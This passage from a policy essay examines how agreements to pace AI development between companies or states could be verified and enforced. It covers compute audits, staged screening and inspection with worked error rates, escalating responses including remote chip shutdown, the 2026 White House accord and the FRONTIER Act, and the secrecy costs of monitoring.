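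Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead. If this means 6 percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported a 20% capability share might really be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. But the AI Futures Project's proposal leaves only about 5% for capability research, which is less than the error. An auditor would also have to allow for honest mistakes. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a company exactly at its limit would appear to exceed it half the time.

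The same logs could help verify a deployment lag. Entries for running models record which model ran and when, so an auditor who knew when a model's training ended could look for any use in the following nine months. The parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as the end of training, since companies often keep adjusting a model after the main run.

Compute totals also depend on definitions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that accounting standards should be hard to game and should not discourage responsible risk management. For example, a company might run fewer safety tests if they counted towards its compute limit.

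A pacing agreement could instead limit capabilities directly. The AI Futures Project considers a version that would let companies advance when they had strong evidence of safety, but notes that judgements of risk are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested a more objective measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, even a precise measurement of perplexity could be poor evidence of compliance.

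The Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, proposes to begin pacing only when automated AI research passes a risk threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safer uses. The threshold adds another test that can go wrong. A false positive would slow companies down unnecessarily, and a false negative would delay the limits.

### How late the evidence arrives

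Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments in verification: when the operator acts, when it commits to a record of what it did, when the verifier checks the record, and when any penalty follows. Verifiers generally want short gaps between these moments, but operators may prefer long ones because old information is less useful to a rival.

One proposed compromise is for the operator to hand over a cryptographic commitment at once and reveal the information later. The delay could be long at first and shrink as trust grew. But the verifier would have to open some records at random during the delay, or a false declaration could go unnoticed until the end.

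According to Baker and colleagues, the cost of checks rises roughly in proportion to their frequency. They add that getting a result a few hours sooner is of little value if governments then take days to discuss it.

The first step in Amodei's plan, placing outside evaluators permanently inside each company, could shorten the observation lag more than frequent reports would. In the repeated game with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 and a large gain from cheating (g = 2), the agreement survived a lag of at most two months. A quarterly inspection could find a violation three months late. A fortnightly report followed by a month of auditing would take up to about six weeks to find one. An embedded evaluator might see a suspicious job on the day it started, and would know about new models long before their release. As a precedent, the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors permanently at every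 nuclear power plant.

Evaluators see only what happens inside the company, and perhaps not all of that if a forbidden project is secret from most of the staff. Years of working alongside the same people may also make them less willing to accuse anyone. Early evidence is often ambiguous, because the first day of a forbidden training run may look the same as the first day of a permitted one. Evaluators' early warnings are therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a finding of a violation.

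### Screening first, then inspecting

A verifier can keep false findings rare by checking each alarm with a second, independent test. Suppose a monthly screen has a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection probability. Every alarm leads to an inspection, which confirms 5% of false alarms and 80% of true ones. If the errors are independent, a complying site has a 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% chance of a false finding each month, and the verifier confirms 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of violations.

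For 200 complying sites checked monthly, or 2,400 checks a year, this compares with two other rules as follows:

| Rule | False findings a year | Detection probability per month | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen alone decides | 24 | 90% | 0 |
| An inspection must confirm the screen's alarm | 1.2 | 72% | 24 |
| The verifier does both every month, and either one is enough | 143 | 98% | 2,400 |

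If 1% of site-months contained a violation, 48% of the screen's alarms would be correct, compared with 94% of confirmed findings. The second stage weakens deterrence only slightly. With the payoffs used for tests A and B, the lowest discount factor at which the threat of ending the agreement can deter cheating rises from 0.36 to 0.41.

Harack and colleagues arrive at a 1% chance of evasion by assuming that either mechanism alone is enough to expose a violator, as in the table's last row. That rule misses fewer violations but produces many more false findings. A verifier could use it for screening, where a false alarm leads only to an inspection, and still require confirmation before accusing anyone.

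Correlated errors could undo most of the benefit of a second stage. Suppose half of the screen's false alarms come from unusual but legal jobs that also confuse inspectors, who wrongly confirm 50% of them. The verifier would then make 6.6 false findings a year instead of 1.2. In the worst case, inspectors would confirm every false alarm, and the total would return to 24. Correlation would do less harm to detection under the staged rule, which detects up to 80% of violations if the inspection can confirm the same ones that the screen catches. But if a positive result on either test is enough for a finding, correlation can raise the share of missed violations from 2% to as much as 10%. The two stages should therefore rely on different kinds of evidence, such as a power reading followed by an examination of records.

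Delay also makes inspections less reliable, because a computation leaves little trace. If half of all violators could remove the evidence before inspectors arrived, an inspection's chance of detecting a violation would fall from 80% to 40%, and the two stages together would catch only 36% of violations. Records sealed at the time of the computation would reduce this risk. Inspectors may also be slow because they are busy. If each inspection took a team three weeks, 24 false alarms a year would create 72 weeks of work, which is more than one team could do. The backlog would grow and the response window would shrink.

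### From an alarm to a response

If a finding can have only one consequence, the verifier has to choose between overreacting to weak evidence and ignoring it. Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps for ambiguous findings:

1. The verifier asks the operator for clarification.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or activity more intensively, for example by sampling more records or interviewing more staff.
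3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, with the operator's cooperation.
4. In extreme cases, it demands that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. The parties impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability.

The second step also gives operators a reason to keep good records, because even honest operators find investigations a nuisance. The last step is aimed at a state that tries to build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones. If ambiguous violations never had consequences, the state could repeat them indefinitely.

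How strong a response should be depends on how likely a violation is and how much harm the response would prevent. In the staged example, a violation is about as likely as not after the screen's alarm, so switching off the chips makes sense only if, when the violation is real, doing so would prevent at least 2.1 times as much harm as it causes. Once an inspection has confirmed the alarm, this figure falls to about 1.1. If only 0.1% of site-months contained a violation, the two figures would be about 12 and 1.7. A verifier that believes violations are rare should therefore rely more on clarification and inspection before it takes any disruptive step.

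Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause, would make the response much faster. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Chips in the data centres would eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States stop them at any time. The aim is a deal in which neither side has to trust the other.

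A halt takes effect without negotiation, and it can be less destructive than a resumed race because the chips can be restarted. But if each of two governments had a 1% chance per month of halting the chips over a false alarm, the chance of at least one such halt in a year would be 21%. A government could also threaten a halt to win an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would guard against misuse, but an accused government with a veto could block the action. Neither rule helps against unregistered chips.

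The opposite response is for the other side to resume development as well. Companies already reserve a similar right. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Such a clause reduces the advantage gained by cheating, but it also lets one company's breach, or a false report of one, lower everyone's standards. A more proportionate version would let the others exceed their limits only by about as much as the violator had, and only for a fixed time.

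Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions of past arms control agreements, where experts from both sides discussed ambiguities and technical violations. The War on the Rocks article proposes a jointly governed secretariat that could request site access. Under this proposal, the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Agreeing on the consequences beforehand would leave less to argue about during a crisis, though the parties could still disagree over whether a breach had occurred.

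Harack and colleagues would let automated tests settle routine cases and bring in human assessors when the result was unclear. The assessors would work in a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected, and for each question they would report only whether the operator had complied. The operator could refuse a test, but other states might treat refusal of a clearly reasonable test as a sign of guilt. In the most sensitive cases, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years afterwards to keep what they had seen secret, which Harack and colleagues acknowledge would usually be unworkable.

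### The White House accord

The one-page accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 includes hardly any of this. In it, the companies say they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Their only firm promise is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the pact for binding nobody and leaving the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. It was written by a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, the agreements negotiated for that committee must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Words such as "believe" and "should" would be unacceptable in them, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

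Trump has described the accord as "morally binding" and said it would involve a lot of self-policing. Self-policing is possible in theory because players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation without a court. But the companies need to be able to see whether rivals are complying, and the accord provides no shared signal of compliance and no agreed response to violations. The companies could establish both by using their regular meetings to agree on common reports and auditors.

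A law could turn such promises into duties, but someone would still have to enforce them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require safety frameworks, risk reports and incident reports, and would create an emergency power to shut systems down. A single official in the Commerce Department would enforce it. The blogger thezvi objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that if this official took no interest, nobody else could act, because the bill would permanently bar states from enforcing their own rules.

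### What monitoring gives away

States may reject even a well-designed regime. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because the access that shows whether a state is complying can also expose weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war. A state may therefore prefer an arms race to inspections.

Harack and colleagues note that the conflict between verification and secrecy is worst when the information is very sensitive, when inspectors have to see much more than they need, and when spies and satellites have not already revealed it. All three conditions apply to AI. A company's programs and models are among its most valuable secrets, directly checking a training job means looking at them, and a rival can learn little about them from outside.

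Most of the proposed solutions limit the information that leaves the site. The verifier's tests would run on the operator's data inside a protected computer, and only the result would leave. If each of 200 sites produced one yes-or-no result a month, the total would be 300 bytes a year, far too little to contain a model. But a rival could still use AI to infer secrets from such reports, which is the danger the War on the Rocks article describes. Progress on detection could therefore make a government less willing to be monitored.

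The verification methods that protect secrets best are also the least ready. Scher and Thiergart warn that the protected computing in today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Physical inspections are possible now but more intrusive. States that want an agreement soon may therefore have to reveal more than those that can wait for better technology. They could limit what they reveal by keeping AI chips away from military sites. Harack and colleagues also describe mobile data centres in shipping containers, which both sides would inspect before the owner moved them to a secret location. They call the idea highly speculative, partly because the monitoring data might reveal where the containers were.

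The War on the Rocks article suggests a less demanding agreement, in which states would declare large training runs in advance but not limit their size. Each side would have warning of the other's runs, and neither would have to stop training. But a state that expected its lead to bring a decisive advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

Some critics of Plan A worry more about government power than about secrets, and call its chip rules Orwellian. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules resemble US rules for controlled medicines, under which factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections. The comparison works better for registration and inspection than for switching off chips, since the government cannot switch off a medicine after it is sold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues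 are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the risk of badly designed regulation. They recommend developing verification technology now, so that governments could use it if they later decided to slow AI down.
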